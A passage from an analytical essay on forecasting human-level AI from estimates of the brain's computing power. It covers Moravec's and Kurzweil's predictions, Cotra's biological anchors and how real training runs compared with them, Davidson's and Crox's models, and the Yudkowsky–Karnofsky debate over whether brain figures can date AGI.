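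The price seems to have fallen much more slowly than Grace guessed. In November 2025 a cluster of 8,192 Nvidia H100 chips set a TEPS record of about 4.1 × 10^14. If each chip rents for about $2 an hour, matching the brain's communication would cost roughly $700 an hour at the bottom of Grace's range and $25,000 at the top. Small clusters tend to follow more links per chip, so the lower figure may be closer to $100. Even so, the calculation implies that the price fell about sevenfold in ten years, while her guess implied a fall of several hundredfold.

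### What the machines could do

The machines in the table did not match people, so the software did not arrive as soon as the hardware did. In 2004, when a $6 million computer had reached Moravec's 1988 brain figure, he was helping to build factory vehicles that navigated by sight, and he rated their onboard computers at the level of a guppy. His simplified model for Hanson, in which AI arrives in year 20, also failed if year 1 was 1998.

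Robot builders could not afford a supercomputer, but cheaper machines did not produce human-level AI either. By 2017 a good gaming computer could perform 10^13 operations a second, and AI could beat the best human players at Go but not hold a sensible conversation on any subject. Around 2020 AI could produce fluent text, but developers had trained those systems on far larger machines than a personal computer.

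Moravec also gave dates for intermediate stages. In *The Universal Robot*, he expected a first generation of robots, arriving between 2000 and 2010, to be able to clean bathrooms, cook gourmet meals and tune up cars. A second generation would learn from experience by 2020, and a third would rehearse tasks in a simulated world by 2030. His 1998 prediction of small robot vacuum cleaners by 2005 came true, but the general-purpose household robot did not arrive by 2010.

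Moravec also got the order of events wrong. He thought that robots would have to master seeing and moving before they could reason like people, which was the order in which these abilities had evolved in animals. But language models learnt to write essays and computer programs while household robots still struggled with ordinary chores. Moravec had matched each generation of robots to an animal's brain and then to the computing power that would be available. He could use the brain figures to estimate roughly how fast computers would be, but not to predict which abilities would come first.

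In his 1998 paper, Moravec correctly anticipated an important part of how AI is now developed. He predicted that large computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as those in robots, would learn from huge sets of examples under human supervision, and that manufacturers would then copy the results into many cheaper machines. AI companies now do something very similar when they train a model once and run many copies of it. The broader claim that faster computers would help AI has also held up much better than the assumption that human-level software would appear once computers reached a particular speed.

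Some later forecasters gave up that assumption. In Mother Jones' *Human Power Computers Are Not Too Far Over the Horizon* (2018), a journalist took 30 petaflops as the brain's computing speed and expected affordable computers that fast in about a decade. He thought software was "almost certainly the gating item" and would take two or three decades. He had calculated that the price of computing had fallen sevenfold in four years, whereas the yearly halving in Moravec's example would have cut it sixteenfold.

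### Dates that have not arrived

It is too early to judge the main AI forecasts. Legg's 50% date is 2028, and Kurzweil has long expected a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029, which means holding a typed conversation that judges can't tell from a person's. The deadline for Moravec's robots is 2038 or later. AI has improved enough that the failures of 2004 and 2017 are not sufficient reason to dismiss these dates. For example, OpenAI says it reached the research-intern milestone in September 2026.

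The forecasts will also be hard to score. Legg gave a probability of 50%, and a single outcome, such as human-level AI arriving in 2030, can't show whether that was the right number. Kurzweil's Turing test is more specific, but a program could pass it and still be unable to do most people's jobs. Moravec wanted robots that could also see, move and handle objects as well as a person, so a program without a body, however capable, would not meet his standard.

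A correct date would be only weak evidence for the method, because forecasters can start from very different estimates of the brain's computing power and still arrive at the late 2020s. Kurzweil's estimate is 2,000 times Moravec's 1988 figure, but if the price of computing halves every year, the two estimates give parity dates only eleven years apart. Forecasters can shift the date by another decade or so by choosing a different machine price, and then add a few years for software.

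If a computer passes Kurzweil's test in 2029, it will probably depend on a data centre that cost billions of dollars and on training that no household could afford. Kurzweil would have the year right, but the $1,000 computer in his calculation would have had little to do with the success.

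## What happened when the brain figure was turned into a training budget?

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used a brain figure to estimate how much computation developers would need to train transformative AI. She gave them a 50% chance of being able to do it by 2052. She was close on how much computing power they could buy by 2025, but they learnt to use it far more efficiently than she expected. With up-to-date growth rates, similar calculations give a date near 2030.

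Moravec and Kurzweil estimated how many operations per second the brain performs. Cotra instead estimated how much computation it would take to train a system like the brain. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) treats this change as the next step in the same line of forecasts. The change partly fills a gap in forecasts based on hardware parity, which leave out the computation needed for training.

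### From the brain's speed to a training run

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) took 10^15 FLOP/s as her central estimate for the brain. She raised it to 10^16 for a transformative AI model because she expected the designs available in 2020 to be somewhat less efficient than the brain's. She defined a transformative model as one that could make the economy grow about ten times as fast, doubling it in roughly four years.

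Cotra then estimated the model's size. In most neural networks, each parameter takes part in 1 to 100 operations every time the network runs. Judging by how fast people read, speak and react, a model that works at human speed might run between once every ten seconds and ten times a second. Together, these ranges imply 10^13 to 10^17 parameters. She centred her estimate on about 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in a human brain. Her estimate, which she derived from computing speed, is therefore close to the chip makers' rule of one parameter per synapse.

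A larger network also needs more examples to learn from. Cotra assumed that a network with P parameters needs 1,700 × P^0.8 examples, so doubling the number of parameters raises the number of examples by about 74%. For 3 × 10^14 parameters, the formula gives about 6.5 × 10^14 examples, or about two per parameter. DeepMind's Chinchilla results, published two years later, suggested about 20 tokens per parameter for language models, roughly nine times as many.

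The last input is the length of each example, which Cotra called the effective horizon length. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, defines it as the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to the system has made it better or worse. The effect of a change is clear almost immediately if the program predicts the next word, but might take months to show if it runs a company.

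The training budget is the product of the three quantities:

Training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per example × number of examples

A subjective second is one second's worth of thinking at human speed, however quickly the computer gets through it.

Cotra tried the formula on a smaller problem, training a model to learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does. She assumed a network between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 3 × 10^9 parameters and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second. With each example an hour of play, the formula gives about 6.5 × 10^10 examples and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have cost $200 million at an optimistic 2020 price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar. She was not surprised that nobody had spent that much on a system with little commercial value.

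For a transformative model, multiplying her central values with an example length of about nine hours gives 2 × 10^35 FLOP. Her median for that length is 3 × 10^34, probably because she combined a range of values for each input instead of multiplying single numbers. This difference matters little here because her estimates for different example lengths differ by a factor of millions.

The formula magnifies any error in the brain figure. With a higher figure, the model needs more compute to run, and because it is also larger, it needs more training examples. Raising the brain figure tenfold raises the training budget about 63-fold. If Cotra had started from the popular figure of an exaflop (10^18 FLOP/s) instead of 10^15 FLOP/s, her budgets based on the size of the brain would have been about 250,000 times larger.

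### How long is an example?

Cotra called the effective horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought that anything from one second to several years was plausible.

Cotra's main reason for considering long examples was that people learn new skills from very little experience. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 3,000 years to read, and DeepMind's AlphaStar played the equivalent of 400,000 years of the video game StarCraft. A model that could replace scientists or a wide range of workers would have to learn new work much faster than that. Cotra doubted that researchers could design such an efficient learning method by hand, so they might have to train a model to be good at learning. Evolution did something similar with animals, but each test of whether one brain learnt better than another took a generation, which for large animals is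 months or years.

On the other hand, developers might avoid the need for such long examples. People can reward individual steps of a long task that look sensible, much as adults praise a child for doing homework. A model can also learn short steps of reasoning and then chain them together. Some skills, such as the rules of arithmetic, carry over from small problems to large ones. OpenAI's program for the game Dota reached a high standard with a horizon of only about two minutes, although matches typically lasted 20 minutes. This was largely because it was so good at fast fighting that its mediocre strategy did not matter much.

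Most useful work involves both short and long skills, and the average length of a training example depends heavily on the mix. Cotra imagined a training programme that gives a fixed share of its examples to skills lasting about a second, the same share of the remainder to the next longer skills, and so on up to skills that take about 32 years. The average example lasts 15 minutes if that share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%.

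She could not say which mix was right, and noted that much of people's disagreement over dates came from their different intuitions about it. She divided the possibilities into short, medium and long horizons and made a separate estimate for each.

### The six anchors

Those three estimates are the neural network anchors. Cotra added three others, each based on a different biological quantity. The table gives her median for each in FLOP, assuming 2020 training methods.

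| Anchor | What it assumes | Median training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | a person's computation from birth to about 32, adjusted upwards | 10^27, later raised to 10^28 |
| Neural network, short horizon | a brain-sized model; examples of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 |
| Genome | a model as fast as the brain with only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | a brain-sized model; examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 |
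| Neural network, long horizon | a brain-sized model; examples of 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 |
| Evolution | the computation done over evolution since the first neurons | 10^41 |

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10^24 FLOP. Cotra expected developers to need more than that, so she allowed for learning methods worse than a child's and arrived at 10^27. She then shifted probability away from the lowest amounts of compute in general, which raised the median to 10^28. Some people quote 10^24 as her estimate, but it was her starting figure and is 10,000 times smaller than the median she used.

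For the genome anchor, Cotra assumed a model with the brain's computing speed but only about 750 million parameters, because the human genome holds about 750 megabytes. The idea is that evolution searched for short genomes that build good brains, and researchers might do the same. She was sceptical, partly because existing networks performed at most about 100 operations per parameter at each step, and this one would need millions. Mice and people also have genomes of almost the same length, so on this theory a model that learns new video games should have cost only a couple of million dollars to train. Researchers had tried to build such models without much success.

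The evolution anchor requires the most computation, because it assumes that developers would have to repeat as much as evolution used. Cotra gave it substantially less weight than the neural network anchors, which she relied on most. Holden Karnofsky says in Cold Takes that the neural network anchors account for most of the result. Cotra gave the six anchors a combined weight of 90% and reserved the remaining 10% for the possibility that all of them were too low.

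The lifetime and evolution medians differ by a factor of 10^13, even though both anchors use the same brain figure. The three neural network anchors alone span a factor of ten million, and they differ only in the length of the examples. So the brain figure was the starting point, but an assumption about learning had far more effect on the budget.

### From a budget to a date

In 2020 nobody could have paid for most of these training runs. At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, the medium-horizon run would have cost $300,000 trillion, thousands of times what the world produces in a year. Cotra therefore needed to estimate how the cost would fall and how much developers would be willing to pay.

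She assumed the price of computation would halve every two and a half years after 2025. The most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that amount would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's annual output. Better training methods would also reduce the computation required. For the medium-horizon anchor, she assumed it would halve every two years until it had fallen about a thousandfold.

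On these assumptions, developers could afford the medium-horizon run in about 2042. Cotra expected a dollar to buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025, so a billion dollars would buy 4 × 10^26. By then the requirement would have fallen from 3 × 10^34 to about 5 × 10^33 FLOP, which is still 13 million times more than a billion dollars would buy. Falling prices, rising spending and better methods together shrink that gap by a factor of about 2.6 a year, so closing it takes 17 years.

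Cotra repeated this kind of calculation for her whole range of possible compute requirements. She took the share of that range that developers could afford in a given year as the probability that they could train transformative AI by then. This gave a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, as the blogger Scott Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022). The median is later than 2042 because she also gave weight to the long-horizon and evolution anchors, and to the possibility that every anchor was too low.

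Karnofsky thought this was the best available method for a "best guess", though he acknowledged that it had little history. Cotra published the report as a work in progress and asked people not to share its graphics widely on social media. By 2022 she had brought her own median forward to 2040.

### What the real training runs showed

Developers have since passed 10^24 FLOP by a wide margin. OpenAI's published numbers for GPT-3 (175 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens and six operations per parameter for each token) give a training budget of about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The figures for later models are outside estimates. Epoch AI identifies Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025, as the first model in its records above 10^26 FLOP.

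The last column of the table gives each budget as effective compute, the amount needed to train the same model with 2020 methods. The conversion uses Epoch's estimate that methods became three times as efficient each year.

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of 10^24 | Effective compute, 2020 methods (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 0.3 | 3 × 10^23 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 20 | 5 × 10^26 |
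| Grok-3 | 2025 | over 10^26 | over 100 | over 2 × 10^28 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 500 | 1 × 10^29 |

Training GPT-4 took about twenty times as much computation as Cotra estimated for a human lifetime. The model could pass exams and write working programs, but it did not make the economy grow ten times as fast. This rules out the simplest version of the lifetime anchor, in which developers' learning methods are as efficient as a child's.

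Models took longer to exceed Cotra's adjusted median of 10^28. GPT-4 falls short of it even when measured in effective compute, while Grok 4 exceeds it about tenfold. Since Grok 4 did not transform the economy either, the lifetime anchor now looks too low even with Cotra's allowance for poor methods. But the anchor is a range around a median, so exceeding the median tenfold makes the anchor less likely without ruling it out. Cotra also doubted from the start that it was the right anchor.

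Whether AI companies have trained a model with more computation than a human brain performs in a lifetime depends on the estimate used for the brain. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s gives 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP over 32 years, and Grok 4's estimated training compute exceeds the top of that range. A brain running at an exaflop would perform 10^27 FLOP in that time, twice the estimate for Grok 4, so by that figure no model in the table has had as much training as a person.

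The training runs also provide a test of Cotra's economic assumptions. She expected the largest run of 2025 to use about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, and Grok 4 used an estimated 5 × 10^26. That is close for a forecast made when the largest language model had used less than a thousandth as much. But the comparison tests only the combined effect of her assumptions about the price of compute and spending, so errors in the two could have cancelled out.

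Cotra probably underestimated how fast spending on the largest training run would grow. She had it doubling every two years, which is an increase of 41% a year. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. These companies also use their computers to serve customers and run experiments, so their total spending could grow faster than the cost of the largest training run, but growth in the total probably raises that cost too.

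None of these models has reached the neural network anchors, which mattered most to Cotra's forecast. The lowest of these, the short-horizon anchor, has a median of 10^31 FLOP, about 80 times Grok 4's effective compute.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Alexander nevertheless considers the short-horizon anchor ruled out. He cites METR, which measures the length of the tasks AI can complete. He points out that AI can already do most tasks that take people a few seconds and is working its way through tasks that take hours, yet AGI has not arrived.

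This argument seems to mix up two kinds of horizon. METR measures how long a person would need for the tasks that an AI system completes. Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience that goes into each training example. Developers trained language models mainly to predict the next token, a very short example, and then added training on longer tasks. If models trained this way can do work that takes people hours, short examples may be more useful than Cotra feared. She had listed the possibility that short-horizon skills would carry over to longer tasks. METR's results therefore fit the short-horizon anchor at least as well as they count against it.

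### How one benchmark led to a slow forecast

Cotra's largest mistake was about algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. She wrote that she had spent less time on it than on any other main part of her model, and that many readers would want to change her assumptions.

Her main source was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They trained six image-recognition programs, dating from 2012 to 2019, until each could sort photographs as well as AlexNet, the best program of 2012. The newest needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet. The computation needed had halved roughly every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year.

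Cotra then lowered this rate. Researchers had been competing directly on that benchmark, and she thought they would make less progress on a broad goal that nobody could measure yet. A transformative model might also depend on solving several separate problems, such as vision, language and motor control, all of which would have to require less compute. She settled on an improvement of roughly 30% to 40% a year.

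Epoch later put the rate at about threefold a year for the most advanced models. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that later researchers found the apparent rate can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. By 2019, matching AlexNet had become an easy task for which researchers had already found most of the available savings, while frontier models still had plenty of room to improve.

Cotra's own adjustment accounts for only about a quarter to a third of the error, measured in orders of magnitude. If she had used Hernandez and Brown's result unchanged, she would still have assumed efficiency gains of 1.7 times a year, while the later estimate was 3. Over five years, gains of 3 times a year reduce the compute needed for training by a factor of 243, compared with about 14 at 1.7 times a year and less than 6 at 1.4.

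She had good reason to be cautious, since algorithmic progress on a narrow benchmark might well be faster than progress on general ability. But she missed that progress on the benchmark she chose was unusually slow, for a different reason.

### How much faster did effective compute grow?

Growth in effective compute is the growth in training compute multiplied by algorithmic progress. In a February 2026 comparison, Alexander used Epoch's estimates that training compute grew 3.6 times a year and algorithmic progress added a factor of 3.0, for a combined growth of about 10.7 times a year. Training compute grew because of higher spending, cheaper computation and longer training runs, the last of which Cotra had left out.

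Alexander writes that Cotra, and Davidson in a later model, expected growth of 3.6 times a year. That figure looks like a mistake, since he also gives 3.6 for the growth in training compute alone. Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 multiply to growth of about 2.4 to 2.6 times a year, depending on the rate of algorithmic progress, so her error was larger than he suggests.

The table redoes the calculation for the medium-horizon anchor with different growth rates to show which assumption mattered most. It starts from her estimate of 4 × 10^26 FLOP for 2025 and ignores all limits on spending and further improvement.

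| Growth rates used | Growth in effective compute per year | Year the medium-horizon run becomes affordable |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's own | 2.6 times | 2042 |
| Cotra's, with faster growth in training compute | 5.1 times | 2035 |
| Cotra's, with faster algorithmic progress | 5.6 times | 2032 |
| Both faster rates | 10.7 times | 2030 |

Correcting algorithmic progress alone brings the date forward by ten years. Using the faster growth in training compute brings it forward by seven years on its own, but by only two more after algorithmic progress is corrected. This supports Alexander's view that algorithmic progress caused most of the error, at least for the anchor nearest the middle of Cotra's range.

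The last row also requires somebody to pay for the training. A run in 2030 would use nearly 4 × 10^29 FLOP and, at the prices Cotra expected, cost about $200 billion, close to the most she thought anyone would spend. Developers could not keep increasing their budgets at the same rate for much longer, so the forecast date is near 2030 if the trends last until then and considerably later if they don't.

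Faster growth also makes the choice of anchor less important. The gap between the short-horizon and long-horizon medians takes about 17 years to cross at Cotra's growth rates, but less than seven if growth is 10.7 times a year. Starting from an exaflop estimate for the brain would delay the forecast by about 13 years at her rates, but by only five at the faster rate.

Cotra let readers change these inputs, and she published cautious and aggressive versions of the forecast. But within each version she used fixed rates for the price of computation and algorithmic progress, while her training requirement was a wide probability distribution. Before the error was obvious, Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, criticised the model as overconfident because it used single values for such important quantities (quoted in Astral Codex Ten). He also guessed correctly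 that algorithmic progress would be faster than she had assumed, though he was writing two years after Cotra and had more data.

This made early dates look less likely than they should have. Cotra gave only a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, which is later than the date the corrected growth rates suggest. If she had allowed for a reasonable chance that methods would improve two- or threefold a year, she could have given those years much more weight without changing the brain figure or the anchors.

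### Davidson's model and Crox's report card

Cotra treated transformative AI as arriving once the training budget is large enough. But less capable AI might help researchers design better chips and training methods before then, which would bring the date forward. Tom Davidson built a model that includes this effect in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy.

He calculated the effective compute of the largest training run by multiplying the dollars spent on it, the FLOP that a dollar buys and the quality of the training software. He then linked effective compute to the share of mental work that AI could do, weighted by economic value. His best guess was that moving from 20% of tasks to all of them would take 10,000 times as much effective compute. If effective compute grew 2.5 times a year, the rate in the original model, this increase would take about ten years without any help from AI. At 10.7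 times a year, it would take just under four.

In the model, software and hardware improve faster as AI takes over more research tasks. That increases effective compute, which lets AI take over still more tasks. Davidson's additions moved the median from 2053 to 2043, according to Alexander. In the central scenario of the interactive version, AI fully automates the economy in about 2040.

In 2025 John Crox checked Davidson's inputs against Epoch's data and reran the model. He estimated that effective compute was growing about 12-fold a year, slightly more than the 10.7 in Alexander's later table. The faster growth moved the predicted date for full automation from 2040 to late 2034.

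Crox also lowered the compute required for full automation, which had at least as much effect. Davidson had set the requirement at 10^36 FLOP with 2022 methods. Crox judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and he estimated their effective compute at about 10^27 FLOP. He followed Davidson's curve from that point to 100% and got a requirement of 2 × 10^32 FLOP, 5,000 times lower than Davidson's. This change alone moved the date to 2032, and both changes together moved it to late 2028. Crox then allowed for slower growth as training runs became too expensive and considered a range of scenarios, which gave an average date of 2030.

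Alexander's summary leaves out the second change. He writes that the model gives 2030 when Crox reruns it with Epoch's numbers, which suggests that better growth data explains the whole shift. Epoch's measurements support the first change quite well, but the second depends on Crox's estimate of 2.5%, which he admits is hard to ground in evidence. He thought anything from 1% to 10% was reasonable and did not rule out numbers outside that range.

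The second change also reduces the brain's role in the forecast. Davidson's requirement of 10^36 FLOP came from the same approach as Cotra's anchors. Crox replaced it with an estimate based on what AI systems could do and how much compute had gone into them. In the updated model, which forecast 2030, the brain's speed and number of synapses had little effect on the date.

Crox notes that better methods may not simply multiply the value of computation, as the model assumes when it uses effective compute, and that a method that helps one generation of models may not help the next. Combining different improvements into a single number also hides that they may help with some tasks and not others. The model treats a task as automated as soon as automating it would be profitable, but companies can take years to adopt a system that is already good enough to do the work.

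In his central scenario, AI can automate at least 20% of AI research tasks by the end of 2026, half by the end of 2027 and all of them by the end of 2028, so the scenario can be checked soon. Effective compute rises by about five orders of magnitude between 2022 and 2028, and then by about ten in the two years around full automation. No past data can confirm that second increase, because AI has never done most of its own research.

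### Is 2052 still a plausible median?

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander calls a date in the 2050s "no longer plausible" and says that current forecasts run from the late 2020s to the 2040s. He thinks only people who expect today's methods to fail still give later dates. But he admires Cotra's report because she was right that more computation would drive progress and that researchers could measure the improvement.

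Cotra herself moved her forecast from 2052 to 2040 in 2022, and Alexander thinks it is probably earlier still now. Davidson's median was about ten years earlier than her original one, and Crox's average was more than twenty years earlier. Davidson used Cotra's method to set his training requirement and Crox reran Davidson's model, so their dates are not independent evidence against 2052.

The recent growth in effective compute is stronger evidence against Cotra's original date of 2052, which assumed much lower growth rates than those of the past few years. Defending that date now requires arguing that growth will slow sharply, that the compute requirement is near the top of her range, or that the approach is unsound.

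If effective compute keeps growing about tenfold a year, the largest training run will pass the short-horizon median in about 2027 and the medium-horizon median in about 2030. If AI still hasn't transformed the economy after that, anyone who accepts Cotra's anchors will have to put more weight on the long-horizon and evolution ones.

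## What can a brain figure tell a forecaster?

A brain figure can suggest how much computing power should be enough for human-level AI, but it helps little in predicting when somebody will work out how to use that power. Forecasters have argued since 2021 about whether this limits the figure's usefulness or makes it worthless. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, thinks forecasters should stop using it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped lead Open Philanthropy when it published Cotra's Bio Anchors report, thinks it rules out some dates even though it can't be used to determine the right one.

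### Yudkowsky's argument

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), Yudkowsky argues with imaginary versions of Moravec, Open Philanthropy and a muddled critic called Humbali. Without the jokes, his argument runs roughly as follows:

- The date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind takes at each level of knowledge.
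- Forecasters can draw a graph of the available computing power, but not of the other two.
- A brain uses computation so differently from an AI system that one's consumption is no guide to the other's.
- Nobody yet knows the method that will produce AGI, so nobody can work out its cost.
- A brain figure therefore can't date AGI, and forecasters shouldn't use it even as the middle of a wide range.

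His main example of the difference is speed. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so a brain can fit only about 100 consecutive steps into a quick act of perception. It compensates by doing a huge number of things at once. A chip can do billions of steps in a row. It can imitate a parallel machine by doing the jobs one at a time, but a slow parallel machine often can't imitate a fast serial one, because some steps need the results of earlier ones.

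Yudkowsky also estimates that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than thermodynamics allows. He is confident that people who really knew what they were doing could build a mind as capable as a human's that uses fewer operations than the brain.

*Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* disputes the claim that biology is inefficient, arguing that cells are close to the best possible trade-off between energy and their other requirements. It also estimates that a brain performs 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP in 30 years, and argues that neural networks trained with that much computation already capture a good deal of human ability. GPT-3 and GPT-4 had training budgets near the two ends of that range. If the comparison is fair, brains and AI systems get similar ability from the same amount of computation. This conclusion depends on the estimate that a brain performs about 10^14 to 10^16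 FLOP/s, and on how much of human ability one thinks those models had.

### Why not forecast in watts?

Yudkowsky thinks predicting that AGI will arrive when computers match the brain's FLOP/s is as bad as predicting that it will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts, which they could do decades ago. He argues that the FLOP/s prediction looks more respectable only because we know much less about how brains use computation than about how they use energy, where we can see how different brains and chips are.

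In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky describes a world in which he would take a forecast in watts seriously. In that world, AI would improve steadily as it used more power, not counting wasted power. Insect-like abilities would have appeared at roughly an insect's power consumption, and AI would have begun to succeed at vision and speech as its consumption came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. There would also be no better measure. He thinks computation is a better measure, since extra power is mainly used to do more computing.

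This seems right, since developers have repeatedly found that models improve with more training compute, and nobody has found anything similar for watts. But that trend only relates AI systems to one another and doesn't show where a human would fall on the scale. To get that from a brain figure, a forecaster has to assume that researchers' programs use computation about as well as the brain does. Karnofsky says only that there is some reason to expect them to come "somewhere near" it. The assumption can be far off when nobody has the right program, as it was for the computers that reached Moravec's figure in 2004 and 2017.

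### Does hardware set the pace of research?

Yudkowsky treats knowledge as a separate quantity that nobody can graph. In a comment on Yudkowsky's dialogue, the researcher Carl Shulman replies that knowledge depends partly on hardware, because researchers with more computing power can run more experiments and try methods that would have been pointless on smaller machines. Computing power has also grown by many orders of magnitude, while research labour has grown by only a few. He therefore thinks forecasters should model all these inputs but give most attention to hardware.

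Shulman draws several conclusions that don't require an exact brain figure. AGI is more likely to need an amount of computation in the middle of the range than an amount smaller than an insect brain's. It is more likely to be developed in years when investment in computing is growing fast, because developers are then trying budgets that nobody has tried before. If that growth stalls, the chance of success in each later year falls.

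Paul Christiano, another researcher in the discussion below the dialogue, tested how much of the progress in chess came from hardware. He compared Fritz, which won the world computer championship in 1995, with the much later program Stockfish 8. To win in 1995, a team could have spent about 50 times less on computing with the newer software, or over 1,000 times less with the newer hardware and the old software. The relative importance of hardware and software depends on the playing strength used as the standard. Hardware seems to have contributed more by the 1995 standard, but software looks far more important by the 2015 standard, because Christiano found that the old program could hardly be scaled up to that level at all.

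That second result supports Yudkowsky. He points out that if better methods halve the computation required every two or three years, as Cotra assumes, researchers became about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. Techniques from 2006 should then have been able to reproduce any AI achievement of 2021 with 50 times as much computing power, which he finds absurd. In 2006 researchers had no standard way to turn a lot of extra computation into better results. Training one bigger model wouldn't have helped much in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, and the leading team won the 2007 award by averaging 107 separate models.

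Mark Xu, also commenting on the dialogue, suggested a way to reconcile these observations. Each method improves with more computation until it levels off, and new methods matter mostly because they level off later. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, replied that this could justify using a brain figure as an upper limit on the computation needed. If researchers reliably find the best method for the machines they have, they should match the brain by the time they have as much computation as it does. She didn't think it justified Cotra's neural network anchors, which assume that today's methods keep working up to a brain-sized network.

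Efficiency gains are easiest to convert into extra computing power while the basic method stays the same. Forecasters looking a few years ahead can often assume it will, but a 30-year forecast like Cotra's depends on changes of method averaging out.

### Can anyone cap the cost of an unknown method?

Cotra answered Yudkowsky's claim about unknown methods before he made it. In a passage of her 2020 report that Karnofsky quotes in his reply, she argues that once developers can afford one route to transformative AI, somebody will plausibly have taken either that route or a cheaper one. If she is right, a forecaster can use one known route to estimate the latest date by which transformative AI is likely to arrive, without knowing what the cheaper routes are.

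She expected her model to be too optimistic about years as close as 2025, because developers would still need time to collect data and test their systems. She expected it to be too pessimistic about a date like 2075, since people would probably have found an entirely different path by then.

The same reasoning applies to estimates of the computation evolution used. Yudkowsky calls a figure of about 10^43 operations ridiculous, because re-running evolution is what someone with no idea how to design a mind would do. Karnofsky agrees that it makes a poor central estimate. But he thinks people can use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did, which would make the figure an upper limit on what they need. Both think the figure is too high, but they disagree about whether a limit that high is useful.

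Yudkowsky's better objection is that an approach sets an upper limit on how long advanced AI will take only if that approach would eventually work. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT-3, trained with the methods of the time, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to the existing design would probably work, given enough computing power and decades of improvement. Models have since gone well beyond GPT-3, which favours Karnofsky's view so far, but scaling wasn't the only change. Developers also added reinforcement learning and let models work on a problem for longer.

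Developers might also have enough computing power but lack the right training data. A reader of Karnofsky's reply argued that GPT-3's developers were lucky to have so much ready-made text, and that nobody knows what data would teach the hardest skills. Another reader answered that a company spending $10 billion on a training run could spend $1 billion to employ 2,000 professionals for five years to build training tasks. That ought to work for jobs that experts can break into exercises with checkable answers, but it's less clear how to write exercises for choosing a good research question.

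### Bounding a date

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky concedes most of the criticisms he had heard of Cotra's model. It "acts as if" developers will build transformative AI by brute trial and error and as if computing power were the only serious obstacle, and he thinks both assumptions are probably false. Unlike a climate model, which is meant to include every major influence on temperature, Cotra's model leaves out influences that are almost certain to matter, so Karnofsky doesn't treat its output as the most likely year.

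He uses it to decide which probabilities he would find hard to defend:

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's own probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about two-thirds | one-third to 90% |

He reasons that by 2060 developers will be able to afford almost any training run that Cotra considered, including one for a model ten times the size of a brain, and will have had 40 years to solve the other problems. He would be mildly surprised if they failed. On most subjects, that would lead him to put the probability of success at 60% to 65%, but he lowers it to 50% because he thinks anyone who predicts something so dramatic has a burden of proof.

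The brain figure supports only the lower limit of each probability range. If developers will be able to afford more than enough computation by 2060, that is a reason not to set the probability too low, but not a reason to cap it, since they might succeed much sooner with much less computation. Karnofsky's upper limits come from his burden of proof and the lack of a strong positive argument for early dates. In his reply to Yudkowsky, he says that Cotra's report gives people who expect AI soon for reasons unrelated to biology no argument for changing their minds.

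Used this way, a brain figure is mostly useful for answering people who think human-level AI is centuries off because it would take unimaginable amounts of hardware. Yudkowsky, however, was objecting to reading Cotra's probabilities as a rough central estimate, and she did recommend reading them that way. She had considered whether they were deliberately low and decided that the distortions ran in both directions.

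In Yudkowsky's dialogue, an imaginary Open Philanthropy asks how he can say both that Cotra's calculation is uninformative and that its date is predictably too late. Yudkowsky admits that "there's some justice to that". He thinks the calculation tells us very little, and he expects AGI sooner for separate reasons.

### Is a bad number better than none?

Humbali, the muddled critic, argues that an uncertain forecaster should at least move towards the biological estimate, since it is the only base rate available. A base rate is how often something has happened in similar cases. Yudkowsky answers that people inventing AI are too unlike evolution producing a brain for one to serve as a base rate for the other.

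Humbali then argues that because Yudkowsky expects AGI well before 2050, his probabilities are more concentrated than Cotra's. If Yudkowsky might be wrong, Humbali says, he should spread them out, and that would make his median later.

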